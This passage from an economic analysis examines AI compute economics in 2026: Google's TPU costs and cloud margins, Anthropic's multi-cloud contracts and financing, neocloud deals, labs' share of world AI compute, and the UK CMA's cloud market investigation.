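In the Azure example, a customer spent $100 on tokens, and the chips that produced them would have rented for $40 and cost their owner $24. Suppose $16 of that $24 was the price of the hardware. A company that designs its own chips avoids the markup an outside buyer pays. Morgan Stanley's Brian Nowak, quoted in IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*, expects Google to sell TPU systems at a 30% gross margin. At that margin, hardware that costs a buyer $16 costs Google about $11, and the total cost falls from $24 to $19.

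The table shows what a cloud would earn from these chips in three uses. For Claude, it assumes a $40 infrastructure fee and the 16% revenue share that Anthropic paid Amazon and Google on average in 2025.

| Use of the chips | The cloud receives | Profit with its own chips | Profit with bought chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling its own model's tokens | $100 | $81 | $76 |
| Selling Claude's tokens | $56 | $37 | $32 |
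| Renting the chips out | $40 | $21 | $16 |

Owning the model adds $44 to the profit on a token sale, but owning the chip design adds only $5. These profits exclude the cost of developing the model, which is far larger than the cost of adapting someone else's.

The $5 saving matters more when prices are low. If competition cut the price of the $100 of tokens to $22, a model owner with its own chips would still make $3, while one with bought chips would lose $2. Cheap chips protect Google in a price war, although it could still lose customers to a better model.

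### Separate chips for training and serving

Google's seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood, handles both training and serving. Alphabet (2026) says it has ten times the performance of its predecessor. For the eighth generation, Google designed separate chips for training (TPU 8t) and serving (TPU 8i).

Google's decision to design two chips supports part of the Georgian team's 2025 forecast that specialised hardware would gain ground as serving grew. Designing two chips costs more than designing one, so Google must expect enough work of each kind to justify the expense. Its judgement is also worth more than a start-up's because it runs both kinds of work on a huge scale.

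But the forecast was about market share, and the existence of a serving chip is weak evidence of that. Google has not published how many of each chip it makes. The TPU was already a specialised alternative to graphics processors before the split, and the hyperscalers still buy tens of billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's chips each quarter. Even large sales of TPU 8i would not prove that data-centre capacity was shifting to paying users, because labs could use the chip to generate text for reinforcement learning.

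Specialisation also makes it harder to move chips between jobs. Suppose each specialised chip does its own job 30% faster than a general chip but the other job 30% slower (invented figures). If every chip does its own job, the fleet produces 130 units of work, compared with 100 for general chips. If demand shifts and a fifth of the chips have to do the other job, output falls to 118, and if half do, it falls to 100, the same as for general chips. Google can probably keep the mismatch small because its own research and products use both types, but a customer with one main workload may have little use for the other type.

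### Results for July to September 2026

Google Cloud grew faster than AWS or Azure in the third quarter. The revenue and operating income below are from Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), and the earlier revenue figure is from Haranas.

| Google Cloud | July–September 2025 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $15.2 billion | $30.7 billion |
| Operating income | $3.6 billion | $11.1 billion |
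| Operating margin | 23.7% | 36.2% |

Google Cloud's revenue, which includes sales of TPU systems, rose 103%. The unit kept about 48 cents of each additional dollar of revenue as operating income, almost the same as AWS, but it did not pay for most of Gemini's research.

Google Cloud's backlog reached $561 billion, up from $514 billion three months earlier. Alphabet expects to turn a little over 55% of it into revenue within 24 months, or about $39 billion a quarter on average. If Google can build enough capacity and its customers can pay, existing contracts alone would bring in more per quarter than the whole cloud business does now. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's total backlog, which is slightly larger than the cloud's, includes a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI. Google partly owns Crux AI, so this contract is weaker evidence of outside demand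 than the rest of the backlog.

Google is already short of computing capacity. Usage of Gemini 4 Argon, released in October, grew 3.5 times as fast as Gemini 3's in its first week on Google's developer platform, even though Google had to limit the computing available to it. Alphabet plans to rent more capacity from other companies in the fourth quarter and expects this to put pressure on Google Cloud's margin. Jassy estimates that the margin on rented capacity is 35 percentage points lower than on a company's own. If a tenth of Google Cloud's revenue came from capacity with that gap, its overall margin would fall by 3.5 points.

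Much of the cost of expansion is also still to come. In the first half of 2026, Alphabet spent $80.6 billion on buildings and equipment but charged only $13.6 billion of depreciation against its profits, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026). Wheatley reports in *Alphabet's stock sinks after shocking investors with top-and-bottom line miss* (2026) that the company plans to spend more than $300 billion in 2027. Rijo adds that Alphabet has guaranteed $98.5 billion of other companies' commitments for data centres and power equipment, so it could have to pay for some capacity meant for those companies.

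### How much of the growth came from selling hardware

Alphabet includes TPU system sales in Google Cloud's revenue, along with cloud services. It began booking revenue from these sales in the second quarter of 2026 and expects most of the revenue from its current agreements in 2027. Kurian called the sales "a meaningful contributor" to third-quarter growth and said growth without them was very strong, but gave no figure for either.

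Nowak forecasts that Google will sell 3.2 gigawatts of systems for $84 billion in 2027, or about $26 billion per gigawatt. At that price, the 0.3 gigawatts forecast for the second half of 2026 would bring in about $8 billion. If half of that came in the third quarter, the rest of Google Cloud took in roughly $26.7 billion and grew roughly 76%.

That is probably too low. Google Cloud's revenue rose by $4.7 billion between the first and second quarters and by $5.9 billion between the second and third. If $4 billion of third-quarter revenue came from hardware, growth in the rest of the business must have slowed sharply. If the rest again added $4.7 billion, hardware contributed a little over $1 billion and the rest grew about 95%. In either case, Google's cloud services grew much faster than AWS or Azure.

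At a 30% gross margin, selling a megawatt of systems brings in a one-time profit of about $8 million. In the AWS example, renting out a megawatt earned about $4.8 million a year, so the total profit from renting would overtake the profit from a sale in less than two years. If the same figures apply to TPUs, Google earns more by renting them out, as long as it has the buildings, power and cash. Selling makes more sense when Google lacks one of these, because the buyer supplies the site and pays for the equipment on delivery.

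Google still has to buy the components first. Alphabet's inventory, mainly TPU hardware for sale and its own devices, rose from $2.4 billion to $10 billion in the first half of 2026. Further stockpiling helped push the company's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, to minus $9.1 billion in the third quarter. A $5.2 billion European fine accounted for more than half of that shortfall. Kurian said Google already has contracts for all the TPU stock, which reduces the risk of being left with unsold chips.

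### Who pays for Gemini's research

Google Cloud books the revenue from Gemini's tokens, but most of the cost of the research behind the model appears elsewhere in Alphabet's accounts. Alphabet's *FAQs and General Information* puts the cost of developing general AI models under "Alphabet-level activities", which Alphabet does not charge to any division. These activities cost $5.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026, up from $3.0 billion a year earlier. Ontiveros and colleagues therefore call the rise in Google Cloud's margin an illusion.

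The effect depends on how much of the shared cost belongs to the cloud:

adjusted margin = (operating income − s × shared costs) ÷ revenue

Here s is the fraction of shared costs charged to the cloud. In the first quarter of 2026, the cloud had operating income of $6.6 billion on revenue of $20.0 billion. If it had paid a fifth of the shared costs, or $1.1 billion, its margin would have been 27.6% instead of 32.9%.

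| Share of costs charged to the cloud | Jan–Mar 2025 | Jan–Mar 2026 | Apr–June 2025 | Apr–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, as reported | 17.8% | 32.9% | 20.7% | 35.6% |
| 20% | 12.8% | 27.6% | 15.8% | 30.9% |
| 50% | 5.4% | 19.5% | 8.4% | 23.9% |
| All | −6.9% | 6.0% | −4.0% | 12.2% |

Research costs make a large difference to Google Cloud's margin but hardly change how much it rose. The reported margin rose by 15 percentage points between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026. If the cloud had paid all the shared costs in both years, its margin would still have risen by 13 points, because revenue also grew quickly. Ontiveros and colleagues are right that the reported margin makes Google Cloud look more profitable than it is, but its profitability did improve.

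No single share of the cost is correct. Google would need Gemini for Search even if it had no cloud business, so one could argue that the cloud should pay only for the extra computing its customers use. A company that sold only Gemini's tokens would have to pay for all the research. Splitting the cost by revenue gives the cloud about a fifth. Charging the whole total to the cloud would be too much, because it also includes legal costs, philanthropy and other corporate expenses.

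If the shared costs were around $6 billion in the third quarter (an assumption based on the earlier trend), assigning one-fifth of them to Google Cloud would reduce its margin from 36.2% to about 32%.

The analysts' estimates also suggest that Gemini's token revenue was too small to explain the improvement. They attribute 36% of Google Cloud's first-quarter revenue, or about $7.2 billion, to AI, and more than 80% of that to chip rental. That leaves at most $1.4 billion for Gemini, Claude and any other AI services. Even if all of that came from Gemini at the 81% margin in the earlier example, the rest of Google Cloud would have had a margin of about 29%, still far above the 17.8% of a year before.

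The margin may have risen partly because Google was using its data centres more fully. Ontiveros and colleagues also suspect that Google received one-off royalties when Anthropic bought TPUs through the chip company Broadcom, which would have raised the margin temporarily.

The $1.4 billion also shows how much Google's model depends on its other businesses. Even if serving had cost nothing, token sales would have covered only about a quarter of the shared costs. Search and the rest of Alphabet paid for most of Gemini, a source of support that OpenAI and Anthropic don't have.

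### The opportunity cost of a chip

In January 2025 Doug O'Laughlin, who writes the newsletter Fabricated Knowledge, made a point similar to Toby Ord's, that reasoning models had brought marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit) back to the technology industry. O'Laughlin therefore expected the hyperscalers to need much more capital as usage grew.

Ben Thompson quotes this argument in *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* (Stratechery, 2026) but disagrees about the kind of cost involved. A company that has bought AI chips will run them all the time, because electricity costs far less than the chips. Producing one more answer therefore adds little to its bills, but it uses a chip that could have done other work. The opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative use of that chip.

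In the earlier example, the chips cost Google $19. If Google uses them for Search while Gemini customers are waiting, it gives up $100 of token sales. If no Gemini customers are waiting but it could rent the chips out, it gives up $40. If the chips would otherwise be idle, it gives up nothing. So the cost of an AI answer in Search depends on how scarce chips are, even when the answer takes the same amount of computing.

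Thompson's distinction works well for a fixed number of chips, but over a year or two, O'Laughlin's point is stronger than Thompson allows. Google keeps buying chips because use keeps growing, so a lasting increase in the number of answers raises its costs. When the shortage ends, the opportunity cost will fall, but Google will still have to replace its chips as they wear out or become obsolete.

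For now, Google has good reason to give Search chips even when its AI answers earn little. In the third quarter, queries grew at their fastest rate in five years, but growth in search revenue slowed to 12%, from 17% in the previous quarter. Alphabet's managers gave several reasons, including that AI Mode, the conversational version of Search, earns less per query. Google could have used some of those chips for paying cloud customers. But Search and related services took in $63.4 billion that quarter, so an AI feature that protected 2% of that revenue would be worth almost as much as all of Google Cloud's token sales at the start of the year.

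Google can also reduce the conflict by using fewer chips for each answer. In the second quarter, it cut the cost of an AI Mode response to the lowest level since launch while adding more advanced features, according to Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026). When chips are scarce, this is worth more to Google than the direct cost saving, because it can sell the freed capacity.

Claude has to compete for the remaining capacity. Ontiveros and colleagues think Google has enough capacity for a successful AI lab, but too little left for its cloud to grow as much as AWS. They expect Google to add much less capacity for Claude than Amazon does. Selling TPUs doesn't solve this shortage if chip production is the bottleneck. Thompson describes Anthropic's TPU purchase as taking supply from Google, because the manufacturer, TSMC, can make only a limited number of chips.

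Like Google, Meta runs a large advertising business and develops its own models, but it has no cloud customers to turn away. Thompson thinks this gives Meta an advantage in serving consumers. Google has to decide whether each chip is worth more serving a person searching for a hotel or a company running an agent.

### Whether integration helps more in training or in serving

Test-time compute makes it more valuable for a company to design its own chips, because it increases the computing bill that cheaper chips reduce. In the example from the table, Google saves about 20% of the cost of chips by designing its own. The invented model in the opening section cost $500 million to train, so Google would save about $100 million on training. On serving, it would save only $20 million if answers were short, but $800 million if they were 20,000 tokens long.

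A chip shortage reduces this advantage in training. If Google trains Gemini on chips it could rent to Anthropic for $40, it loses $40 in rent, however cheaply it made the chips, and Anthropic would pay the same $40 to use them. Google still gains from making chips cheaply, but it could get that gain by renting them out, without training any models.

Google's main advantage in training is that it can use one model in several businesses. If the cloud business pays a fifth of the $500 million, it needs to recover only $100 million from its customers, whereas a company that sells only tokens has to recover the full $500 million. This advantage grows as leading models cost more to train. It also lets Google continue expensive research when its cloud customers prefer another company's model.

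In serving, owning the model matters most when Google runs out of chips. If it has to rent extra capacity from another company at the full $40, it keeps $60 from selling Gemini's tokens, $16 from selling Claude's and nothing from renting the chips out again. A cloud without its own model has only the last two options, so Google can afford to pay more for scarce capacity. Its plan to use other companies' computing in the fourth quarter is consistent with that.

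Owning the chips, models and cloud therefore adds more to Google's profit when serving capacity is scarce, as long as customers want Gemini. Google's results so far show only part of this benefit, because most of Google Cloud's AI revenue in early 2026 came from renting out chips. Gemini's token traffic has since grown faster than the cloud's revenue, which suggests that the mix is shifting toward Gemini, unless token prices have fallen just as fast.

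Google also needs successful training to keep this advantage. If Gemini fell behind and a customer moved to Claude on Google Cloud, Google's profit on $100 of tokens would drop from $81 to $37. If the customer instead bought directly from Anthropic, which ran Claude on its own TPU systems, Google would earn nothing from the tokens.

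## Anthropic's compute contracts: bargaining between a lab and its clouds

Anthropic rents computing power from all three hyperscalers, and each of them also sells Claude, owns part of Anthropic and develops competing models. Anthropic had to publish the main terms of these relationships in its share offering prospectus, which it filed on 26 October 2026 and amended in November.

### What Anthropic owes the three clouds

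*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimum payments in the first November amendment. The backlog row is based on the assumption that each cloud counts the whole minimum in its backlog.

| | Google | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum payment | $121.3 billion | $110.0 billion | $44.9 billion |
| Period | April 2026 to July 2033 | May 2026 to April 2036 | November 2026 to mid-2033 |
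| Average per year | $16.5 billion | $11.0 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Share of the cloud's backlog | 22% | 19% | 7% |
| Anthropic can leave if | Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix it | Amazon does the same | Microsoft does the same, or fails to deliver part of the capacity (for that part only) |

These contracts set minimum payments, so if Anthropic bought only $90 billion of services from Amazon by April 2036, it would owe the remaining $20 billion, subject to some adjustments.

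Once Anthropic has signed a contract, it can't get a lower price by threatening to move the work to another cloud. But the clouds have to build the capacity before they can collect payment, and Microsoft loses the revenue from any block it fails to deliver.

Anthropic owes the three clouds about 26 times as much as its own customers have committed to pay it. Kahn reports that its backlog of customer contracts was about $10.8 billion in June, and that about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use. Anthropic has been trying to narrow the gap by offering cheaper tokens to customers who sign multi-year contracts with fixed minimums.

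### Why the published totals differ

Journalists working from the same prospectus and its amendments have put Anthropic's commitments at between $390 billion and $900 billion. Their totals differ mainly because they included different items.

| Total | What it appears to include |
|---|---|
| $276.2 billion | The three clouds' minimums |
| $389.9 billion | The same minimums as of October, plus the SpaceXAI deals at full length |
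| $475 billion | All of that, plus the neoclouds Nscale and Lambda |
| $542–567 billion | $417 billion of agreements, plus an estimate for future TPU capacity |
| Up to $750 billion | The $475 billion, plus the TPU estimate and leases on chips |
| $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases, including some signed after September |
| $900.9 billion | The same, updated on 10 November |

Kahn's $389.9 billion is the sum of $114.5 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon, $44.9 billion for Microsoft and $120.5 billion for SpaceXAI, so it combines minimums that Anthropic can't get out of with a deal that either side can cancel. The Google minimum rose to $121.3 billion a week later, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

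The range of $542–567 billion comes from Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. It includes $125–150 billion for TPU capacity that Anthropic expects to receive between 2028 and 2031. Anthropic leaves this sum out of its table of obligations because the price and amount of capacity are still uncertain. Kahn's $750 billion seems to include the top of that estimate. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, gives a different total of $800 billion in chip contracts.

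The official total is larger than any of these, even though it excludes the TPU estimate. The minimums, the SpaceXAI deals, the two neocloud deals and the rent for Anthropic's own data-centre programme add up to at most about $600 billion. The remaining $300 billion or so must be in contracts that drew less attention, such as leases on buildings and power.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months from October 2026, a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. The payments due by the end of 2030 average about $106 billion a year. In the third quarter of 2026, compute costs were 58% of Anthropic's revenue. To keep that share while paying $106 billion a year, Anthropic would need average annual revenue of about $183 billion, or 2.7 times its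 annualized third-quarter revenue.

### SpaceXAI: capacity that either side can cancel

Anthropic rents data centres from SpaceXAI, the AI business of SpaceX. xAI built them for its own models. Under the original terms, which Willison (2026) quotes from SpaceX's prospectus, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side could leave on 90 days' notice. By October the two companies had enlarged the deal to as much as $120.5 billion. Zinner reports that payments will reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered everything, which Anthropic expects in December 2026.

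Neither side can cancel during an initial period, which ends in January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other. After that, either side can again cancel with 90 days' notice. If Anthropic left both agreements as soon as it could, it would pay for at most about seven months from December, or $22 billion, which is less than a fifth of the headline figure.

The right to cancel helps whichever side has better alternatives. Anthropic could leave or demand a lower price if there were a glut of compute, while SpaceXAI could ask for more money in a shortage, or take the chips back to train its own Grok models. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30% from the start of 2026 to May, so the clause probably favoured SpaceXAI when the two companies agreed to it.

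Anthropic has paid heavily for computing capacity that it didn't reserve in advance. Rijo reports that short-term contracts accounted for $5.0 billion of its computing costs in the third quarter, about half the total, and that this capacity cost significantly more than it would have under multi-year contracts. SpaceXAI probably supplied much of it, since even the May terms come to $3.75 billion a quarter. If the short-term capacity cost at least 13% more than long-term capacity would have, the premium was at least as large as Anthropic's third-quarter operating loss of $567 million.

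This is partly because of how Anthropic plans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company bases its commitments on a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects. If demand is higher than that, as it was in 2026, Anthropic has to find more chips at short notice, and the suppliers that still have some can charge a high price.

### What neoclouds earn and what they lack

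Anthropic added CoreWeave as a supplier in April 2026 and signed with Nscale and Lambda later that year. Vested Finance's *Anthropic is spending billions to make sure AI demand never runs out* describes the Nscale deal as $45 billion over six years for 460 megawatts of Nvidia chips in West Virginia, starting in late 2027. Vested Finance's *Anthropic’s $35 Billion Cloud Deal* covers Lambda's reported contract for a Texas site that the developer Hut 8 is building.

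The Nscale contract works out at about $16 million per megawatt a year, the same rate 22V Research (2026) gives for both deals. A building with power but no chips rents for about $2 million per megawatt. The neocloud therefore has about $14 million per megawatt a year to cover chips, running costs and interest, and keeps whatever is left.

This is more than the $12 million per megawatt in the AWS example, but the comparison is weak. The $12 million was a rough average over contracts for several kinds of chip, while Nscale will supply Nvidia's newest and most expensive chips.

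Neoclouds have to borrow most of the money for those chips. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much more borrowers with weaker credit pay. Lenders who financed TPU systems for Anthropic charged 5.75% on debt supported by the chip company Broadcom and 8.5% on debt without that support. The unsupported debt is also repaid last, so Broadcom's support explains only part of the gap. Suppose the chips cost $40 million per megawatt (an invented figure) and the neocloud repays the loan evenly, so it owes $20 million on average. The higher rate then costs it an extra $550,000 a year, or about 3% of the rent.

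A neocloud can survive that. Its dependence on a few tenants is more dangerous, because it has little else to sell if one of them leaves. It also buys its chips from Nvidia at full price, and it has no base of business customers to sell Claude to.

Neoclouds still weaken the hyperscalers' position when Anthropic negotiates new contracts, because Anthropic can buy compute elsewhere, but they can do little about the present shortage. Nscale's building won't be ready until late 2027, when Anthropic will already be paying the minimums to all three clouds.

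### Anthropic's means of independence

Anthropic has spent years developing software that assigns work to Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPU, or chips from Nvidia or AMD, according to Forlini. A lab whose models ran on only one kind of chip would have to accept the supplier's terms or spend months adapting its software. Anthropic can instead send its next order to whichever supplier makes the best offer.

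The minimum payments limit how much this helps. If Google offered to do $11 billion of Amazon's work for $9 billion, Anthropic would save nothing by moving it, because it would still owe Amazon the $11 billion. The software gives Anthropic leverage over new orders and capacity above the minimums. Both are substantial while the company is growing quickly, but would shrink if growth stopped.

The Anthropic Direct programme goes further by letting Anthropic lease computing equipment without going through a cloud, while outside partners find the land and power and run the data centres. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest. That is about $25 billion a year, nearly three-quarters of the average yearly minimum that Anthropic owes the three clouds together.

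A rough calculation suggests why Anthropic wants to do this. At Morgan Stanley's forecast price for Google's TPU systems, a megawatt of equipment costs $26 million, or $5.2 million a year over five years. A powered building adds $2 million a year and interest at 7% adds about $0.9 million, so the total is about $8 million a year before electricity and staff. The clouds' rent in the AWS example was $12 million. Even if the true saving is much smaller, the alternative limits what a cloud can charge Anthropic for its next contract.

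In return, Anthropic takes on risks that a cloud would normally bear. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) points out that some of Anthropic's power contracts run for 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases. If Anthropic needs fewer chips in 2032, it can let the leases end but must keep paying for the power. At the end of June 2026, it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, while it had spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year.

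Broadcom has offered to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion for its chip rent. The loan carries 9% interest, which Anthropic can add to the debt instead of paying in cash (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). If Anthropic borrowed the full amount at once and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion.

Anthropic Direct also leaves the company dependent on Google's chip designs, which Broadcom helps turn into finished systems. 22V Research expects custom chips from Broadcom to make up more than 70% of Anthropic's computing capacity by the end of the decade. Anthropic would then rely on Google more for chip designs and less for rented data center space.

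### The clouds' means of influence

Amazon held 14.7% of Anthropic and Google held 13.7% after the share offering in November, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Amazon also has loans to Anthropic that it can turn into shares, which would raise its stake to 23.8%. Amazon had agreed to a limit of 12%, but it could waive that limit and evidently did.

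These stakes give the clouds little direct control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by business partners. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) confirms that the clouds' shares are in this class, while a company owned by Anthropic's founders holds 50.1% of the votes.

If Amazon charged Anthropic $1 more for compute, Anthropic's profit would fall by $1, and Amazon, as a shareholder, would bear 14.7 cents of that loss. Amazon would still be about 85 cents better off, so its stake only mildly restrains its prices. The stake gives Amazon a much stronger reason to keep Anthropic in business. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) values the two companies' holdings at more than $300 billion. Anthropic's minimum payments to them total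 $231 billion, and much of that will go toward the clouds' costs of supplying the compute.

In March 2026, Google agreed to provide up to $20 billion more if Anthropic met revenue targets and certain terms in its computing contracts with other companies. Google may delay the money tied to the targets. Amazon offered another $15 billion in installments of $5 billion, each of which depends on Anthropic reaching computing capacity milestones in its contracts with Amazon.

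This hold weakened when Anthropic sold shares to the public. It sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $94 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Seven suppliers, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of non-voting shares. Zinner (2026) puts the company's proceeds at about $117 billion after costs. Google's purchase also reduced the financing it still offered Anthropic to $10 billion. Google and Amazon together could now withhold at most $25 billion, and Anthropic had just raised almost five times that amount.

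The clouds have more influence through their control of scarce chips. Anthropic warns investors that its suppliers could put their own AI products first. The minimum payments guarantee the clouds' income but don't entitle Anthropic to more capacity than it has contracted for. When it needs more, it has to ask its competitors or pay the short-term price.

The clouds' access to business customers may last longer than the chip shortage. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue came through cloud marketplaces in the first half of 2026. Anthropic can build data centres with partners more easily than it can persuade thousands of companies to approve a new supplier and pay a separate bill.

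### What happens when revenue falls

Suppose a lab owes $10 billion a year for compute and has revenue of $20 billion. If revenue falls by 30%, to $14 billion, the lab still owes $10 billion for compute, which is now 71% of revenue instead of 50%. The money left for salaries and everything else falls from $10 billion to $4 billion, a drop of 60%.

The lab could protect itself by renting half its capacity under contracts that it can cancel. Suppose that capacity costs 20% more, and that the lab's need for compute falls in line with its revenue:

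| | All compute fixed | Half cancellable |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cost in a normal year | $10.0 billion (50% of revenue) | $11.0 billion (55%) |
| Compute cost when revenue falls 30% | $10.0 billion (71%) | $7.4 billion (53%) |
| Left for other costs in a normal year | $10.0 billion | $9.0 billion |
| Left for other costs when revenue falls 30% | $4.0 billion | $6.6 billion |

The cancellable contracts cost $1 billion more in a normal year and save $2.6 billion in a bad one. They save money on average if the lab puts the chance of a bad year above about 28%. A lab that could not survive on $4 billion might want them even if bad years were less likely.

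They don't help if revenue falls because competitors have forced down the price of tokens. The lab then has just as many answers to produce, so it still needs all its chips. Longer answers would make this worse if customers wouldn't pay more for them.

A 30% fall in Anthropic's revenue from its third-quarter level would have raised compute spending from 58% of revenue to 83%. The company could stop renting some of its short-term capacity and could shift chips between research and serving. Moving chips to research would keep them in use but wouldn't bring in revenue to pay for them.

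Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the share offering brought that to roughly $249 billion, not counting any spending since. That is 3.5 times what it owes over the twelve months from October 2026. One bad year would therefore not stop it from paying the clouds, but several in a row could, as its payments rise.

### If the lab cannot pay

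When a lab stops paying, the cloud still has the chips, so how much it loses depends on what another tenant would pay for them, as with OpenAI and Azure. Suppose the cloud was collecting the $10 billion a year in the example at a 40% margin, so its costs are $6 billion. If a glut has halved rents, it gets $5 billion from new tenants and loses $1 billion a year.

This gives the lab some bargaining power. If the lab offers to pay $7 billion, the cloud does better by accepting than by looking for new tenants who would pay $5 billion. A cloud that also owns shares in the lab, or earns a percentage of its sales, has even more reason to agree.

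Anthropic gets part of its capacity through a more elaborate arrangement, described in Epoch AI's study of the company's financing. A company created for the purpose borrows up to $34.5 billion, buys more than a gigawatt of TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the systems sold. Broadcom then covers whatever is still owed on the $30 billion it backs, up to a reported limit of $29 billion.

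Suppose Anthropic stops paying when the lenders are still owed $24 billion, of which Broadcom supports $20 billion, and the systems sell for $12 billion. The supported lenders receive the $12 billion from the sale and the other $8 billion from Broadcom. The remaining lenders lose whatever part of their $4 billion they can't recover from Anthropic.

Google has taken on a similar risk for the buildings. Five developers have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of data centres, which the neocloud Fluidstack will rent to supply capacity to Anthropic. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google covers part of the loss. At Lake Mariner, one of the sites, Google can pay the missing rent and take over the lease.

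If Anthropic failed, Google would lose a customer worth about a fifth of its cloud backlog and most of the value of its stake in the company, and it could owe money on data centres that it never used. But it might also end up with powered buildings suited to its own chips, which would be valuable if computing power were still scarce.

### How much of the world's AI compute the labs use

A cloud's chance of replacing a failed lab as a customer depends on how many others want the chips. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated how much computing capacity five leading labs were using at the end of 2025, measured in the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips. The last column divides each estimate by 16 million, Epoch's figure for all AI chips in operation, assuming new ones take three months to install.

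| Lab | H100 equivalents | 90% range | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

The five labs together used about 38% of the world's AI compute. If installation takes six months, only about 12 million chips were in operation, which raises the share to 51%. Epoch AI thinks the true figure was probably below half. The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic leave out the chips that clouds use to sell those labs' models through their own services, which could add up to about 5% of the world total.

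OpenAI and Anthropic are taking a growing share. OpenAI's computing capacity roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's tripled, and Epoch AI thinks Anthropic's was probably growing even faster than OpenAI's. Epoch illustrates what would happen if the two labs started with 20% of the world's compute and kept quadrupling while the total kept tripling:

share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

The labs' share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% in five. Epoch doesn't present this as a forecast. Long before then, they could grow only about as fast as chip production, and faster production would need far more investment than the roughly $1 trillion a year companies already spend.

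For now, the clouds could replace Anthropic fairly easily. It used about 7% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and at that year's pace the total grew by that much in less than a month. If Anthropic left, the clouds could in principle compensate by delaying new chips for about that long. If Anthropic used a quarter of the total, the delay would be about three months. It would be longer still if the cause of Anthropic's failure, such as a general loss of interest in AI agents, also reduced demand from everyone else.

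## The UK cloud investigation: why firms buy models from the cloud they already use

Anthropic can offer its next chip order to several suppliers, but ordinary businesses rarely shop around for cloud services. Fewer than 1% of customers switch providers in a year, according to the *Summary of final decision* (2025) from the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator. The CMA spent almost 22 months investigating what keeps customers from switching.

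### How the CMA studied the market

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, began looking at cloud services in October 2022 and referred the market to the CMA a year later. According to the CMA's *Cloud services market investigation*, a four-person inquiry group then published working papers, held hearings with AWS, Microsoft and Google, and issued provisional findings in January 2025 and a final decision on 31 July.

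The group was wary of surveys the companies submitted because it had not seen the full questionnaires, the response rates or the methods used to recruit respondents, as the CMA's *Appendix C* explains. It relied partly on in-depth customer research by the firm Jigsaw. It also studied the largest providers' worldwide profits and found that Microsoft and AWS had for years earned returns well above their cost of capital.

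The CMA published market shares as ranges to protect commercial secrets. These are for 2024 and cover the UK and the European Economic Area, with the direction of change since 2020:

| Provider | Rented computing, storage and networks | Platforms for building and running software |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 30–40%, rising | 20–30%, rising slightly |
| AWS | 30–40%, falling | 10–20%, stable |
| Google | 5–10%, rising | 5–10%, rising |

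UK customers spent £10.5 billion on these services in 2024. If prices were 5% higher than in a well-functioning market, customers would be overpaying by about £500 million a year. The CMA gave this as an illustration and did not estimate the actual overcharge.

Few customers use more than one cloud. The CMA's *Appendix I* puts the share at 6.8% in 2020 and 7.5% in 2023, but warns against reading these figures as precise. Large customers use several clouds more often, but they usually still spend most of their money with one provider.

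Many customers told the CMA that the costs of moving to another cloud outweighed the benefits. Many also praised the quality of their current cloud, so satisfaction may also explain the low switching. Fewer than 1% of customers switch each year, so even a rival that won all of them would have to grow mainly by winning new customers or new kinds of work, of which AI is the largest in years.

### Fees, discounts and licences

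Clouds charge customers egress fees to move data out. The CMA concluded that these fees discourage customers from switching or using several clouds, especially small customers and those with a lot of stored data. Technical differences add to the problem, because each cloud has its own features and interfaces, and engineers trained on one can't easily work on another.

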